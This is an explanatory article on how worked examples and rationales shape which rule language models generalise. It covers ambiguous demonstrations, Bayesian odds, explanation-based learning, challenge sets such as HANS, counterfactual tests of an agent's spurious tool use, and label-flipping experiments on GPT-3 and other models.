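# How worked examples and stated rationales shape what a model generalises

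## Why examples leave open what should be learned

In machine learning, a demonstration is an example of a task together with its correct output, and a rationale is text, or a set of marks on the input, that gives the reason for that output. People use both to teach tasks to language models, programs that learn to predict text from very large collections of it. A few demonstrations nearly always fit several rules, so they often leave open which properties of the input a model should use and which it should ignore. Researchers study how demonstrations and rationales affect the rule that a model applies to new cases.

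*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a small sorting task. Every text labelled 1 is a positive film review, and every text labelled 0 is a negative restaurant review. Nobody tells the model what the labels mean. They could stand for sentiment (1 for positive, 0 for negative) or topic (1 for film, 0 for restaurant). Both rules fit every example. They give different labels only to texts such as a positive restaurant review, which is a 1 under the sentiment rule and a 0 under the topic rule.

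Sentiment and topic are features, meaning properties of the input on which a model can base its output. Si and colleagues also used the length of a review, its final punctuation mark, words in capitals and the presence of the word "food". In a small enough set of reviews, any of these could match the labels too. Demonstrations are ambiguous when two or more features predict their outputs equally well. If h₁(x) and h₂(x) are the labels that two features predict for a text x, an ambiguous demonstration with label y has y = h₁(x) = h₂(x), while a disambiguating case has h₁(x) ≠ h₂(x). Researchers can also use disambiguating cases to measure which feature a model has learned.

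A model can receive the reviews in two ways. With in-context learning, a user puts the examples in the prompt before the new case, and the model's weights (the numbers set by training) don't change. With fine-tuning, a developer trains an already trained model further on the examples, which changes its weights. The ambiguity is in the examples themselves, so it is present with either method.

More data of the same kind does not remove the ambiguity. If every positive review is about a film and every negative one is about a restaurant, a thousand of each fit a sentiment rule and a topic rule as well as ten did. A bigger sample does dilute the effect of wrong labels and weed out features, such as length, that matched the labels by accident. But it can't separate sentiment from topic unless it includes a complaint about a film or praise for a restaurant. Correct answers on further reviews of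 the same kind don't show which rule the model learned either. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) separates predicting the output for a new query from recovering the concept, meaning the rule, function or program that generated the demonstrations. A model that labels every new positive film review correctly has done the first, but it could be using either rule.

*Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a prompt that pairs Japan with Tokyo and France with Paris, then asks for the partner of the USA. The pairs fit both "capital" and "largest city", so the answer could be Washington or New York. If the pairs were instead Australia with Sydney and Turkey with Istanbul, only "largest city" would fit.

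They also tested the effect on two of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen language models. The models had to complete pairs of a country and a sport after seeing demonstrations that fitted either several plausible rules (ambiguous) or only one (identifying). The test questions were the same in both conditions. With ambiguous demonstrations, the larger model got about 27% right after two examples, 27% after four and 20% after eight. With identifying demonstrations, it got 42%, 54% and 60%. The smaller model rose from 12% to 16% with ambiguous demonstrations and from 18% to 56% with identifying ones. A second task, which matched companies with people such as their founders, gave less clear results. The smaller model improved with more ambiguous examples, from about 74% to 82%, while the larger one fell from 71% to 65%. Identifying examples were better at every count, but their lead did not grow with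 more examples. The ambiguous and identifying demonstrations used different pairs, so they may differ in more than ambiguity. Still, the sports results are what one would expect if extra examples help only when they distinguish between the rules.

A learner's inductive bias is whatever makes it prefer one rule over another that fits the examples equally well. In the learning programs of the 1980s, this bias was usually easy to identify. Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli (1986), in *Explanation-Based Generalization*, describe the common practice, in which the programmer told the program only about the features he presumed relevant, and the program searched among the rules it could build from them. A language model has no such list, and its bias comes from its design and earlier training. Si and colleagues found that two GPT-3 models generally sorted reviews like these by sentiment, but had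 no settled account of how the preference had arisen. A learner needs some bias to get beyond the cases it has seen, but a preference for sentiment is a problem when the user wanted the reviews sorted by topic.

### The odds, worked through

A little probability makes the tie exact. Suppose a learner considers just two rules and, before any example, holds sentiment to be nine times as likely as topic. Suppose too that 5% of all labels are wrong by accident. Bayes' rule then gives the new odds:

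odds of topic to sentiment after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence if topic is the rule ÷ probability of the evidence if sentiment is the rule)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. A positive film review with the label 1 has a probability of 0.95 under either rule, so its ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.95 = 1, which leaves the odds unchanged. After a million such ambiguous examples, the odds are still 9 to 1 for sentiment.

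Adding one positive restaurant review with the label 0 raises the probability that topic is the rule from 0.10 to about 0.68. That label has a probability of 0.95 if topic is the rule, but only 0.05 if sentiment is the rule, because it would then be an error. The label is therefore 19 times as likely under the topic rule, which moves the odds for topic from 1:9 to 19:9, a probability of 19/28.

A rationale can have much the same effect without any new kind of review. Suppose an ambiguous example, a negative restaurant review labelled 0, comes with the sentence "0, because this is about a restaurant". Suppose also that people who label by topic would write that sentence 20 times as often as people who label by sentiment. The odds of topic then rise from 1:9 to 20:9, which is a probability of 20/29, or about 0.69.

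| Evidence | Likelihood ratio, topic to sentiment | Odds, topic to sentiment | Probability of topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 1 : 9 | 0.10 |
| Any number of ambiguous examples | 1 | 1 : 9 | 0.10 |
| One disambiguating example | 19 | 19 : 9 | 0.68 |
| One rationale that points to topic | 20 | 20 : 9 | 0.69 |
| Both, if independent | 380 | 380 : 9 | 0.98 |

The result depends on the factor of 20, which is an assumption about the people who write the rationales. If they often give a wrong reason, the factor shrinks towards 1. A rationale such as "this one is clearly a 0" is equally likely under both rules, so it doesn't change the odds.

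The calculation is a simplified version of a theory that treats in-context learning as inference about a hidden task. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, prove that under this view the ideal predictor's error falls exponentially with the number of demonstrations N, as e^(−αN). The constant α depends on the competing task that is hardest to tell from the right one. The proof requires that any two tasks produce demonstrations with different distributions. Film praise and restaurant complaints alone don't meet this condition. If one review in ten distinguished between the rules, and topic were the true rule, each review would on average add about 0.26 to the natural logarithm of the odds for topic, and it would take about eight reviews to cancel the initial odds of 9 to 1 against it.

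By the same analysis, an instruction copied into every demonstration counts as only one piece of evidence. A rationale pasted from a template under sixteen reviews should therefore shift the odds about as much as it would under one.

This arithmetic is a useful standard for what the evidence supports, but it doesn't show that a neural network multiplies odds. Tong and colleagues treat the Bayesian predictor as a reference that the actual model need not match, and they include the gap between the two as a separate error term.

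### What a rationale can add

In the calculation, the learner's hypotheses already included both rules, and the rationale helped eliminate one. A disambiguating example worked almost as well, so someone who can find a few glowing restaurant reviews may not need rationales.

Rationales can also draw attention to a feature that the learner would have neglected. Suppose a review is labelled 1 if it ends with an exclamation mark, regardless of its sentiment or topic. A learner that gives this rule a probability of zero will never arrive at it by updating its odds, because zero times any ratio is zero. Real learners rarely rule it out completely. More often they fail to find it, because a text has an enormous number of properties and even more combinations of them, and a learner looks at the likely ones first. One of the template explanations that Si and colleagues attached to their demonstrations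 was "The review ends with an exclamation mark. Therefore, the answer is 1". This explanation names the property directly, whereas further examples would help only a learner that already took punctuation into account.

This second use is part of why researchers collect human explanations. *What to Learn, and How* (2021) describes a growing interest in gathering them from annotators to give models useful inductive biases. The idea is much older than language models, and its first exact versions relied on proof.

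### Explanation-based generalisation

Mitchell, Keller and Kedar-Cabelli wanted a program that could learn a general rule from one example. Their method, explanation-based generalisation, takes four inputs: the example, a definition of the concept, a set of background rules and facts (the domain theory), and a restriction on the terms the program may use to express what it learns (the operationality criterion). The restriction matters because the program already has the definition and needs a version in terms it can easily check, such as volume or colour.

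One of their cases is about when it is safe to stack one object on another. By definition, x is safe to stack on y if y is not fragile or if x is lighter than y. The example is a red box with a volume of 1 and a density of 0.1, standing on a blue end table. The description also gives the owners of the two objects. According to the domain theory, weight is volume times density, an object is lighter than another if it weighs less, and an end table weighs 5 by default.

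First the program proves that the example belongs to the concept:

1. The box weighs 1 × 0.1 = 0.1.
2. The other object is an end table, so it weighs 5.
3. Since 0.1 is less than 5, the box is lighter than the table.
4. The box is therefore safe to stack on the table.

The program then identifies the properties the proof used, which are the box's volume, its density and the fact that the lower object is an end table. It discards the colours, the owners and even the fact that the upper object is a box, because no step depended on them. Finally, it works backwards through the proof to find how far the particular values can vary while every step still holds. The resulting rule is that if x has volume v and density d, v × d is less than 5, and y is an end table, then x is safe to stack on y.

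The condition "v × d is less than 5" is a relation between two properties. A program that compares many examples and tries simple features first would have to test a vast number of irrelevant features before reaching it, and might stop at one of them, such as the owners of the two objects being of different sexes. The proof leads directly to the right relation, but the new rule covers only cases to which the same proof applies, so it leaves out fragility, which is in the original definition.

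The method depends on the domain theory, and Mitchell and colleagues concede that a theory strong enough for a proof is unrealistic for most real learning tasks. The theory can be incomplete, as economics is for predicting share prices. It can be intractable, as in chess, where the rules determine the merit of every opening move but no one could carry out the proof. It can also be inconsistent, as their own stacking theory is, because the default weight of an end table may disagree with the weight implied by its volume and density. They still see some use in weaker theories. Economics cannot prove why a share doubled in a year, but it suggests that the company's cash is more likely to matter than its president's middle initial. A plausible explanation can therefore narrow the search without proving anything, and most of the rationales that people now write for language models are of this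 weaker sort.

DeJong and Mooney (1986), in *Explanation-Based Learning*, replied in the same journal with six objections to the method of Mitchell and colleagues. The most damaging is that it generalises too little. Suppose the program has a default weight of 1 for an ashtray but no value for its density. The learned stacking rule requires volume times density, so the program cannot use it to conclude that the ashtray is safe on the end table, although the domain theory would easily support that conclusion. DeJong and Mooney's own system learned from stories, including one in which a kidnapper telephones his victim's father. The call is a step in the explanation, so Mitchell and colleagues' method would include a telephone in the definition of kidnapping, even though a letter would have worked as well. DeJong and Mooney's remedy was to organise background knowledge into larger, reusable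 schemata and keep only the most abstract step that the goal requires, here "communicate". To do this, they replaced the backward pass with a way of tracking substitutions that a program can partly undo.

An approximate theory can also make a rule too broad. An earlier program had learned to define a cup by functions such as "liftable", and had learned from suitcases that a handle makes a thing liftable. DeJong and Mooney point out that it would accept a small pail with a suitcase handle as a cup, though nobody can comfortably drink from one. They wanted the method to include repairing such errors, with the program returning to the faulty step of its explanation after a failed case, so they preferred the broader name "explanation-based learning".

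Two objections are more technical. The first is that how easy a property is to check can depend on the case. "Provable" is easy to check for 2 + 2 = 4 but was hard to check for Fermat's last theorem, which nobody had proved in 1986. What counts as usable should therefore depend on what the learner can do at the time, not on a fixed list of permitted terms. The second is that the algorithm lacked a step, so it could derive correct conditions for a special case while leaving the conclusion in its general form.

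Their last point, and the most relevant to rationales, is that Mitchell and colleagues did not specify where the explanation comes from. A program may construct it unaided or build it around hints, which make some explanations easier to find and others less likely. For example, someone trying to turn electricity into light who is told to "try tungsten" will find the incandescent bulb sooner but will probably miss the neon tube. A rationale written by a person is such a hint. It can save a great deal of search, but it can also pass on the writer's unnecessary steps.

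### Kinds of rationale

Later work uses the word in several senses. Take the review "The soup was cold and the waiter ignored us", labelled 0.

**Marked evidence** is a subset of the input tokens (words or pieces of words) that are relevant to the decision. *What to Learn, and How* calls this a rationale. Marks on "soup" and "waiter" favour the topic rule, and marks on "cold" and "ignored" favour the sentiment rule. But marks only show where the evidence is, so if an annotator highlights all of "soup was cold", both rules still fit.

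**Free text** can name the feature, as in "the review is about a restaurant", but it can also be poor. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) compares rationales for commonsense questions from two datasets, CoS-E and ECQA. For a question about the island country where ferrets are popular, a crowd worker's entire rationale in CoS-E was "great britain is the ferret populer". The ECQA rationales were grammatical and supplied the background knowledge a reader would need, but they all leaked the correct answer. A model trained on such rationales can copy the answer without using the reason.

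**Reasoning steps** are intermediate results on the way to the output. For example, the text describes a meal, so it reviews a restaurant, so the label is 0. Chain-of-thought prompting uses demonstrations that include such steps. In *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, Tong and colleagues bound the error on the whole task by a weighted sum of the errors on the steps. On their account, steps help when the model has already learned each one well and the demonstrations make clear what each step is. If a step is ambiguous, the original problem recurs for that step.

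**Reasons for conduct** state why an assistant should act in a certain way, whereas the other kinds of rationale support a label or an answer. Suppose an assistant in a training example refuses to help a user read his partner's private messages. The refusal alone fits a rule about privacy, phones or quarrelling couples, and these rules differ on whether to help a user recover messages from her own broken phone. Adding a sentence about the partner's right to privacy favours the privacy rule.

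## How to test which feature a model transfers

To find out whether a model sorts reviews by sentiment or by topic, a researcher can teach it with examples on which the two features agree and then test it on cases where they disagree. Si and colleagues put 16 demonstrations in each prompt, eight with each label, and used 1,200 test cases such as praise for a restaurant. They scored the answers by h-accuracy, the share of test cases on which the model's output f(x) equals the label h(x) that a feature predicts:

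h-accuracy = number of test cases with f(x) = h(x) ÷ number of test cases

Each feature has its own h-accuracy, and the two add up to 1. When two binary features disagree about a case, one predicts 0 and the other 1, so the model's answer of 0 or 1 matches exactly one of them. If 900 of the 1,200 outputs match sentiment, the other 300 match topic, which gives 0.75 for sentiment and 0.25 for topic. With three or more labels, the sum can be lower because the model may give a label that neither feature predicts.

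A model can score 0.75 without basing three quarters of its answers on sentiment. It could have followed sentiment on 600 cases and answered 1 on the other 600 regardless of the review. If sentiment predicts 1 for half the cases in each group, 300 of those automatic answers match it by chance, and the total is again 900. Scoring each label separately would reveal this, because the model would match sentiment on all 600 cases where sentiment predicts 1 but on only 300 of the 600 where it predicts 0.

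The test set also has to be balanced. If sentiment predicted the answer 1 for 900 of the 1,200 cases, a model that always answered 1 would score 0.75 for sentiment without using the review. In a balanced set, it would score 0.5 for both features, as would a model that answered at random or one that followed each feature half the time.

Prompted models tend to favour the label that is most common in the prompt or that came last, and reordering the demonstrations can change their answers. Si and colleagues therefore balanced the labels, shuffled the demonstrations and corrected for the model's general bias towards one label. They also averaged over three different sets of demonstrations, which reduces the error that comes from the choice of demonstrations. Extra test cases can't reduce that error. With 1,200 cases, the standard error of a score of 0.75 is only about 0.013, but using a different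 set of sixteen reviews in the prompt could shift the score by more than that.

### Rules and resemblance

A model that labels a glowing restaurant review 1 may have learned a rule about sentiment, or it may be responding to the review's closer resemblance to the positive film reviews than to the negative restaurant reviews. Psychologists call applying a compact rule rule-based generalisation, and relying on overall similarity to stored examples exemplar-based generalisation. *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2022) adapts experiments from psychology to test for this difference separately from a preference for one feature.

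In their design, each input has two binary features, written as two digits. The left digit determines the correct label, and the right digit is a distractor. The combination 11, whose correct label is 1, never appears in training and serves as the test in all three versions of the experiment.

| Condition | Training examples | What a one-feature rule predicts for 11 | What similarity predicts for 11 |
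|---|---|---|---|
| Cue conflict | 01→0, 10→1 | 1 by the left digit, 0 by the right | A tie |
| Zero shot | 00→0, 10→1 | 1 | 1 |
| Partial exposure | 00→0, 01→0, 10→1 | 1 | A tie |

Cue conflict also combines ambiguous training with a test that resolves the ambiguity. Both digits fit the examples, so the answer to 11 shows which digit the learner relies on, but not whether it generalises by rule or by similarity.

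Partial exposure separates learners that look for a rule from learners that rely on similarity. The training examples are 00 and 01, both labelled 0, and 10, labelled 1. The test case is 11. A learner that looks for a rule on one digit can eliminate the right digit, because 00 and 10 have the same right digit but different labels. The left digit fits all three examples, so this learner labels 11 as 1. A learner that relies on similarity counts shared digits. The test case shares one digit with 10, one with 01 and none with 00, so labels 0 and 1 tie, and this learner should be right about half the time.

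Both predictions rest on assumptions. A rule-based learner labels 11 as 1 only if it prefers a rule with one feature to a rule with two, because the rule "the left digit is 1 and the right digit is 0" also fits all three examples and gives 11 the label 0. The other prediction, a tie, depends on how a learner counts its examples. Dasgupta and colleagues balanced the labels, so 10 made up half the training data, and 00 and 01 a quarter each. If every stored example added support in proportion to the digits it shares with 11, the label 1 would get twice as much support as the label 0, giving it a probability of two thirds.

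They defined two measures:

feature preference = accuracy after cue conflict − 0.5

exemplar tendency = accuracy after zero shot − accuracy after partial exposure

The zero-shot condition is the baseline because both kinds of learner should pass it. It shows whether the model has learned the left digit and can handle an unseen value of the right digit. A rule-based learner should do equally well after partial exposure, so the difference between the two conditions should be zero. Dasgupta and colleagues checked this on artificial data with learners whose behaviour they already understood. A linear classifier, which can't combine features in complex ways, had an exemplar tendency of zero. A Gaussian process, which generalises from nearby examples, had a high one, and a very small neural network fell in between.

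The test on real text used a small recurrent network trained on film reviews. The left digit gave the review's sentiment, and the right digit showed whether it contained the word "film". Accuracy on the held-out combination was 84% after zero shot, 19.7% after cue conflict and 30.1% after partial exposure. The feature preference was therefore −0.30, strongly towards the word, and the exemplar tendency was 0.54. The network classified the test reviews, which all contained "film", much more accurately when it had never seen the word in training than when it had seen it with only one sentiment.

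An accuracy of 30.1% is lower than either a rule or a plain tie predicts, so the preference for an easy word probably explains part of the drop. In a further experiment on celebrity photographs, exemplar tendency rose with feature preference across pairs of features. The fitted line still showed some exemplar tendency where there was no feature preference, so feature preference does not fully account for it.

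The network might also have learned the correlation between the two digits, which is 0.58 in partial exposure. Dasgupta and colleagues trained image classifiers on another mixture with the same correlation, and the classifiers' accuracy stayed close to the zero-shot level. The strength of a correlation therefore doesn't determine how a model generalises. But an eighth of that mixture was the test combination, so the test was also easier.

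Label bias is harder to rule out here than in the test with reviews, because the correct answer to every test case is 1. A general bias towards 0 would look like a preference for the distractor after cue conflict. It would also lower the zero-shot score, so subtracting that score removes some of the bias's effect from the exemplar tendency. Researchers have since used partial exposure to study transformers, the type of network behind current language models.

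### Challenge sets

Dasgupta and colleagues could choose which combinations went into training. Researchers rarely have such control over large training sets, so they often start from a shortcut they suspect a model has learned. They build a challenge set, which consists of test cases on which the shortcut gives wrong answers.

A well-known challenge set is HANS, which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built for natural language inference. In this task, a model receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, meaning that the hypothesis must be true if the premise is. They suspected three shortcuts:

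- **Lexical overlap:** a premise entails any hypothesis made of its words. This wrongly gets from "The doctor was paid by the actor" to "The doctor paid the actor".
- **Subsequence:** a premise entails any unbroken run of its words. This wrongly gets from "The doctor near the actor danced" to "The actor danced".
- **Constituent:** a premise entails any complete grammatical unit within it. This wrongly gets from "If the artist slept, the actor ran" to "The artist slept".

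The examples in MNLI, a standard training set of about 393,000 sentence pairs, led McCoy and colleagues to suspect that models learn the overlap shortcut. They counted 2,158 examples that supported the shortcut and only 261 that contradicted it. In 133 of those 261, the premise contained a negation that was missing from the hypothesis, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could handle these with a separate shortcut about negation and still rely on overlap elsewhere. The training data favoured the overlap shortcut but did not fit it perfectly, so errors on HANS mean that the few contrary examples were not enough to stop the model from relying on it.

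HANS contains 1,000 sentence pairs from each of thirty templates. The shortcut gives the right answer for half the templates and the wrong answer for the other half. The dataset is designed so that a model should not fail for an unrelated reason. The nouns and verbs make plausible combinations, so a model can't use plausibility as a clue, and every verb appears in MNLI at least 50 times in each relevant construction.

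Four models trained on MNLI, including Google's BERT, did well on ordinary MNLI test questions. On HANS they were nearly always right when the correct answer was "entailment". When it was not, their accuracy was below 10% in most categories, where guessing would give 50%. The two figures have to be reported separately, because a model that always answers "entailment" gets half of HANS right.

BERT's accuracy also varied within each shortcut. It got 39% right on pairs such as "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" and "The actor saw the doctor", but 0% when the hypothesis swapped subject and object. People found HANS difficult too, but their errors did not follow the shortcuts. Crowd workers scored 75% when the answer was "entailment" and 77% when it was not, and three linguists averaged 97% overall.

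Researchers still use HANS. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) applied it to a fine-tuned Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) trained BERT and RoBERTa, a similar model with more pretraining, on MNLI. BERT scored about 52% on HANS, close to the score of a model that always answers "entailment", and RoBERTa scored about 74%.

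A challenge set can tie a model's errors to a particular shortcut, because the errors occur where the shortcut would produce them. A good score is weaker evidence. The model probably doesn't rely heavily on the three shortcuts in sentences like these, but it may still depend on something the templates don't vary.

### Counterfactual pairs

A challenge set uses different sentences for the cases that fit the shortcut and the cases that break it. A counterfactual pair is two versions of the same input that differ in one feature. If the feature is irrelevant to the task, any systematic difference in the model's output is a sign that the model relies on that feature.

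In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used such pairs to test an agent, a language model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by reinforcement learning, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. The training set had 500 factual questions, for which a search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems, for which Python is useful. In each training run, the researchers added one cue to every factual question, such as a line that looked like a reference to a web index. The cue carried no information about whether a search was needed.

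They then gave the agent mathematics problems with and without the cue and measured the difference in how often it searched:

Δ = search rate with the cue − search rate on the same problems without it

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems not used in training, the agent's search rate was 40.1% with the web-index cue and 0.9% without it, so Δ was 39.2 percentage points. Words such as "web index" might encourage searching even without this training, so the researchers ran the same pairs on the untrained model and on an agent trained on the same questions without cues.

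| Cue | Test problems | Δ, untrained model | Δ, trained without the cue | Δ, trained with the cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web-index line | GSM8K | +0.1 | +1.4 | +39.2 |
| Web-index line | DeepMath | −0.2 | −0.3 | +19.9 |
| "Reference" tag | GSM8K | +0.2 | +1.4 | +20.1 |
| "Reference" tag | DeepMath | 0.0 | +1.0 | +7.7 |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | GSM8K | +0.4 | +1.8 | +9.5 |
| Instruction to put the answer in tags | DeepMath | −0.2 | +1.5 | +21.7 |

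The controls make it hard to attribute the effect to the wording of the cues alone. Someone who checked only the final answers could easily have missed the effect. The agent solved 83.0% of the GSM8K problems with the web-index cue and 84.4% without it, because it could run a useless search and still get the answer right. The shortcut did more harm after training with the answer-tag instruction, when accuracy on GSM8K was 81.6% with the cue and 93.4% without it.

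The effect did not appear for every tool. Yang and colleagues added cues suggesting Python to the mathematics problems in training, but Python use on factual questions rose by at most 5.2 points, compared with 4.1 points for an agent trained without that cue. Their explanation is that the agent had not learned a reliable use of Python for the cue to trigger. Its accuracy on mathematics hardly changed during training, while its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to about 75%. They also added the Python cues to the factual questions, which the agent did learn to answer, and its rate of searching on mathematics problems rose by at most 3.5 points. The meaning of the cue therefore seems to matter as well.

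The explanation is plausible, but it rests on comparing one task the agent learned with one it did not, and those tasks differ in other ways. The evidence also comes from a single model, 30 training steps and one run per condition. On DeepMath, the answer-tag cue raised the search rate by 21.7 points when all the training examples with the cue were search questions, by 11.7 points when 80% were, and not at all when 70% were. This looks like a threshold, but repeated runs might put it elsewhere or show a smoother decline.

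Yang and colleagues could make an exact edit because their cue was a fixed string of text. Changing only the sentiment of a review is much harder. A language model that turns a complaint into praise may also correct the grammar or make the tone more formal, and the measured effect of sentiment will then include the effects of those changes. *RATE* (2024) addresses this problem in tests of reward models, which score other models' responses, by rewriting each text twice. For example, it turns a negative review into a positive one and then back into a negative one. It compares the two rewrites and leaves out the original. Both have been through the rewriter, so the unintended changes should largely cancel, unless the rewriter behaves differently in the two directions, for instance by writing longer praise than complaints.

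Ravuru and Srivastava checked their edits with a short program, which confirmed that the feature was gone, and a second language model, which judged whether the correct label was still the same. In an audit of 100 edits that had passed both checks, 94 had kept the label. Even those 94 could have changed the text's length or style. When a text contained several suspect features, the researchers usually removed them together, so the measured effect is an upper limit on what any one feature contributed.

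### Features outside the test

A test can compare only the features that someone thought to vary. If every positive review in the test set contains "great" and no negative one does, the word predicts the same labels as sentiment, so the two have the same h-accuracy. Counterfactual pairs that replace the word but keep the praise can separate them. Ravuru and Srivastava ran tests of this kind on a BERT sentiment classifier, using two sets of film reviews. They removed words associated with one sentiment while preserving the review's sentiment. The model's probability for the associated label fell by less than one percentage point on average, so none of the 13 word patterns that they could test seemed to matter much by itself.

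Si and colleagues chose their features by hand and list this as a limitation. Ravuru and Srivastava tried to automate the choice. They had a language model propose surface patterns from unlabelled training examples, each written as a small program that returns true or false for any text. A statistical filter kept the patterns associated with a label in two separate parts of the data. The researchers then edited the patterns out of texts to see whether a trained model's predictions changed. The filter kept ten patterns from MNLI, several of which were versions of the overlap shortcut. The edits confirmed that BERT relied on nine of them and RoBERTa on six.

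The edits were needed because a model may not use a pattern that exists in the data. The odds of one label were ten times as high when the premise contained "always" or "every" and the hypothesis contained "never" or "no", but neither model relied on this combination. The search finds only patterns that a simple program can recognise in a text, and Ravuru and Srivastava say that it misses topic and style. It would probably not have found the difference between films and restaurants.

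A model may also follow one feature because it can't use the other. One of the four models that McCoy and colleagues tested received no information about word order, so it could not distinguish "the doctor paid the actor" from "the actor paid the doctor". Its errors on such pairs show a limit of its design rather than a preference. To find out whether the other models had a similar limit, McCoy and colleagues retrained all four on MNLI plus 30,000 new examples built like those in HANS. Most then did very well on HANS, which shows that they could learn the distinctions but had not learned them from MNLI alone. The model without word order still failed on the sentences that required it.

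Retraining can also create a new shortcut. In a variant of the experiment, none of the passive premises in the added examples entailed their hypotheses. BERT then scored 0% on passive premises that did entail their hypotheses, probably because it had learned to treat all passive premises as not entailing them.

A less drastic check is to measure how easily a small classifier can read each feature from a model's internal activations. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) describes earlier experiments that linked the relative ease of reading the relevant and spurious features to how much fine-tuning data a model needed before it relied on the relevant one. Si and colleagues note that this idea is hard to extend to in-context learning. With a prompted model, a researcher can instead use demonstrations that fit only the neglected feature. If the model then follows that feature, it can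 evidently detect it. If it doesn't, it may be unable to detect the feature, or it may prefer the other one too strongly for the demonstrations to overcome.

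## What demonstrations in a prompt teach a model

Demonstrations could improve a model's answers by helping it recognise a task it learned in training, such as judging the sentiment of reviews, or by teaching it a new mapping from inputs to outputs. The difference matters when demonstrations are ambiguous. If prompting works only by recognition, the model will use a feature from a familiar task, and further examples of an unfamiliar rule will have little effect.

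### Recognising a task or learning one

Researchers try to separate the two accounts by changing the labels in the demonstrations. Suppose a prompt contains film reviews with the labels "positive" and "negative". The two accounts predict different outputs when the labels change:

| Labels in the prompt | Output if the model only recognises the task | Output if it learns the mapping |
|---|---|---|
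| Random | The true sentiment | No better than chance |
| Flipped, so that praise is "negative" | The true sentiment | The flipped label |
| Unrelated words, such as "apple" for praise and "chair" for complaints | Either word, about equally often | The right word |

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) used random labels to argue that models recognise the task from demonstrations. Si and colleagues summarise the result as showing that language models could largely ignore the relationship between inputs and labels. A prompt with random labels still contains other clues to the task, such as the format of the examples and the set of possible labels, which Tamkin, Handa and colleagues (2022) mention in *Task Ambiguity in Humans and Language Models*.

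Random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn a mapping from demonstrations. A model that can already judge sentiment doesn't need the labels, so a good score with random ones doesn't show that it couldn't learn from labels if it had to. Flipped and unrelated labels are a better test, because the model can't produce the right output just by recognising the task. Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, and Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) published tests of this kind. According to Si and colleagues, these tests showed that language models can work with flipped or unrelated labels, but that the ability to override what they learned in training emerges with scale. Pan and colleagues called recognising a familiar task "task recognition" and learning a new mapping from the demonstrations "task learning".

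More recent results on small models are mixed. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) argues that small language models cannot flip their labels. After demonstrations with inverted labels, 51.6% of outputs matched the inverted label on IMDB and 52.6% on SST-2, both sets of film reviews. Guessing between the two possible labels would give about the same result. The inverted examples disrupted the models' usual answers but did not get them to adopt the new mapping. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this adds no evidence because the rate counts outputs that match both the true label and the inverted one, which is impossible.

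*Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reaches a more favourable conclusion with models of similar size. It compares transformers with state-space models, which process text without transformers' attention mechanism, and with hybrids of the two. In one task, the researchers changed "hate" to "non-hate" in the demonstrations and scored the models on the changed labels. All the models improved with more examples, and the transformers improved most. The two results may be compatible, since a model can improve with each example and still be far from reversing its labels reliably.

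In *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, Tong and colleagues tested a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, by giving it up to 50 worked additions with a multiplication sign in place of the plus sign, as in 123 × 456 = 579. The model's confidence in the correct digits was low at first and recovered as the examples accumulated. When the sign varied between ×, / and − from one example to the next, the model's confidence stayed low and erratic. So consistent examples can override a symbol's usual meaning, at least in this case. The published curves follow the digits of only one answer, 1345, so they don't show how often the model got such sums right.

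Recognition and learning can also occur together. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) attributes them to different attention heads, which are small components of a transformer. When the labels are 0 and 1, a model may recognise sentiment as a familiar feature, but it must learn from the examples that 1 means praise. If several familiar features fit the examples, it must also select one.

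### Which features GPT-3 followed

Si and colleagues measured that choice in two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 in January 2023. Davinci was a base model, trained only to predict text, while Text-Davinci-002 had also been trained to follow instructions. Their pretraining data differed too, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of instruction training.

They built ambiguous prompts for four tasks. Each task's default feature was the one the dataset's labels record, such as sentiment for reviews. They paired it with one alternative feature at a time and ran the test described earlier, with 16 ambiguous examples and 1,200 disambiguating cases. The table gives the average h-accuracy for the default feature, as a percentage. The remaining outputs matched the alternative.

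| Task | Default feature | Alternatives | Base model | Instruction-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews (IMDb and Yelp) | Sentiment | Topic, length, final punctuation, particular words, capitals | 89.3% | 97.3% |
| Online comments (CivilComments) | Toxicity | Gender, sexuality, religion or race mentioned, length, capitals | 45.8% | 45.9% |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI) | Entailment | Genre, length, negation, word overlap | 31.9% | 66.1% |
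| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | Answer | Question word, overlap, question structure, passage length | 38.2% | 73.4% |

Both GPT-3 models strongly preferred sentiment on average, but the base model only slightly preferred it to topic, following sentiment on 56.1% of the test cases. The instruction-tuned model followed sentiment on 92.4% of the same cases, so the strong preference for sentiment over topic does not hold for GPT-3 in general.

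On comments, neither model had a clear preference on average. But the base model leaned towards two superficial features, following capitals in 67.6% of cases and length in 63.4%. It had no such leaning when the alternative was gender, race or religion.

The models differed most on tasks that require comparing two texts. On sentence pairs, the base model's strongest preference was for genre, which it followed in 88.5% of cases. It followed word overlap, the shortcut that misled BERT on HANS, in 69.5%. It followed length and entailment about equally, and slightly favoured entailment over negation. Si and colleagues describe the base model as preferring shallow features on these comparison tasks, but genre is hardly a shallow feature, since it records whether a text comes from, say, a government document or a work of fiction.

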